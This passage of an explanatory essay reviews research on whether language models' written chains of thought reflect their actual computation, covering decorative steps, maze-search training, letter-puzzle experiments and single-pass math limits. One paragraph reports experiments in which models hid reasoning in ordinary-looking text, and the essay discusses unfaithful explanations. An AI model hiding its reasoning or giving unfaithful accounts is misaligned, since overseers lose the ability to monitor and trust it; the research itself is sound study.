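If the change lowers confidence from 98 to 97 per cent when the earlier steps are intact, and from 20 to 15 per cent when they are altered, the step scores 0.03. Zhao and colleagues called steps that scored 0.005 or less "decorative". On competition mathematics, decorative steps made up nearly 60 per cent of steps in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

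A low score doesn't always mean that a step plays no part in the reasoning. An early step may prepare for a much later calculation, and because the model has to answer immediately, its confidence may be close to zero whichever version it reads. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer. A check that confirms an earlier result also leaves the answer unchanged, whether a person or a model does it.

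However, some of the checks failed. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted earlier numbers but kept a later, correct check, and the model still gave the wrong answer. They then computed the average difference between the activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations at the failed check. At best, this corrected the answer in about 51 per cent of such cases. Whether a written step has any effect therefore depends partly on the activations, which a reader can't see in the text.

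### Training on the wrong search records

If the content of the steps is what makes them useful, training a network on irrelevant steps should do harm. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this at Arizona State University with mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. They used a standard search method called A*, which repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

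$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the distance travelled from the start and $h$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The search leaves a record of every cell it considers, and software can check each entry.

The researchers trained networks with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some learned only from mazes and their solutions. Others also learned to write the search record before the solution. For a third group, they swapped the records between mazes, so that each maze came with its correct solution but the search record from a different maze. The table gives the results for mazes like those in training and for cave-like mazes, which have open chambers and loops.

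| Training | Familiar mazes solved | Cave-like mazes solved | Valid records among correct solutions to familiar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% | none written |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Swapped records | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Correct records, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| Swapped records, then reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 14.4% | 0% |

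Networks trained on the swapped records did slightly better on familiar mazes than those trained on the correct ones. Networks trained on a mixture of the two did worse than those trained on either alone, so consistency seems to have mattered more than relevance. In another set of networks, trained on mazes with loops, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on similar mazes from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of valid records fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The networks were rewarded for correct solutions, which they could evidently produce without valid records.

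Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers, compares intermediate tokens to mumbling to jog one's memory. He told Quanta Magazine that they may fill the context with text that makes a suitable answer easier to retrieve, whatever the words mean. The maze results have another possible explanation. Training on swapped records did not encourage the network to put information about its own maze into the record, so it probably found the path in its activations, using the record's thousands of token positions as working space. The network would then be doing a computation that the text doesn't describe, and that computation need not be retrieval.

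The result is also limited as evidence about chatbots. The researchers chose what the networks wrote, whereas a reasoning model develops its own style of writing through reinforcement learning. Their standard for validity was also strict, since one illegal entry made a record of thousands of tokens invalid. When networks trained on correct records solved a familiar maze, the record nearly always met that standard.

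### Letter puzzles and the "mirage"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), another Arizona State group led by a different Zhao, argue more broadly in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chains of thought work only when a question resembles the training data. They trained small networks to transform strings of letters and write down the intermediate string. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

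The networks were perfect on pairs of operations from their training. The researchers then tested a pair they had left out, the alphabet shift applied twice, which turns APPLE back into APPLE. The networks wrote the intermediate string correctly every time, but only 0.01 per cent of their final answers were right. They seem to have followed the most similar pattern from training, in which the step after the shift was always to move the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into CCYRN.

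Other networks learned the two different operations in only one order. When prompted for the reverse order, they always gave the right answer but the wrong intermediate string, because they still applied the operations in the original order, which does not change the result. A correct step followed by a wrong answer, or a wrong step followed by a right one, is what one would expect if the text and the answer came from separate learned patterns.

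Changes in length and format also caused failures. Networks trained on four-letter strings added or dropped letters when given strings of three or five. Networks trained on one operation at a time couldn't do two, and inserting a meaningless token into the question lowered accuracy. The networks learned the missing pairs after a tiny amount of training on them, around 0.015 per cent of the data.

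Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. If $B$ is the largest possible error on a question and $\Delta$ measures how far the test questions differ from the training questions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. This only limits how badly a network can do. For a pair of operations that never appears in training, $\Delta$ is 1, and the theorem merely guarantees that the error won't exceed a figure at least twice the largest possible error. A network that handled every new pair perfectly would satisfy it too, so the case rests on the experiments.

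Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a network with about 600,000 weights is too small to show anything about reasoning models. He adds that the task involves following a fixed procedure, with no chance to notice a mistake and try something else. He also objects that the paper never compares the networks with people, who also do badly outside their field. He was writing about the paper's first version. The researchers have since trained networks of up to 3 billion weights and fine-tuned two existing models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with similar results. This weakens the objection about size but not the other two.

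The narrow training is probably a bigger problem. Li and Webb's small networks mostly relied on a shortcut when they learned two rules and mostly used variables when they learned ten. The letter networks also had only two basic operations in the main experiments, which did little to teach them that any operation can follow any other. An LLM's training text is far more varied, so the letter puzzles are poor evidence that fluent steps come from narrow learned patterns in large models, though they are good evidence that this can happen.

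The paper's first version also had an example from a large model. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, Gemini reasoned that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. The Decoder tried the question on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, and both got it right.

### Problems that need written steps

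Most of the hint tests used questions that models could answer without much writing. Anthropic mentions this as a limitation, and suggests that on harder tasks a model may have to reveal its real reasoning. A hint can influence an answer without appearing in the text, but if a calculation needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, some intermediate results must pass through the written tokens.

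Greenblatt's test suggests roughly where writing becomes necessary. With the problem repeated five times and no written reasoning, Opus 4.5 could calculate the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105), but it failed to count the eight three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. Models also depended on writing in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where those that lost count within a few steps without a chain of thought could continue for hundreds or thousands of steps with one.

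This makes long chains of thought more informative on hard problems, but they still may not mean what they seem to mean. Young cites experiments by Roger and Greenblatt in which models hid reasoning steps in ordinary-looking text. A model might also write down the numbers it needs but not why it chose its method. Correct intermediate results in a long calculation are therefore better evidence about the process than the explanations around them.

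Models can do more and more without writing out their steps. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, December 2025) estimated how long a math problem must take a person to solve before a model that has to answer immediately fails half the time. For Opus 4.5 the limit was about 3.5 minutes, and the limit had been doubling roughly every nine months. If that continued, it would reach about nine minutes by the end of 2026. The human times are rough, because Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long a strong school contestant would need. The improvement Lindsey reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 fits the trend.

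For comparison, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the length of tasks models can complete in general has been doubling every 131 days, about twice as fast. The two sets of tasks differ, but if both trends continue, models will need to write out steps for their longest tasks while solving more and more short ones without doing so. The chain of thought will then become a less reliable guide to how a model solved a short task.

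The findings on unmentioned hints, contradictory arguments and decorative steps strongly support Goertzel's evidential claim. They support the factual claim much less, because a model that writes an unfaithful explanation may still have reasoned in its activations, as Claude's two paths to 95 show. The letter-puzzle results fit the local-rules account, but only for networks with very narrow training. Models can solve some problems only in writing, which is evidence against the idea that chains of thought are mere imitation, but doesn't show whether the steps express abstract rules or local ones. The architectural claim is slightly weakened because LLMs have become better at solving problems both with and without written steps.
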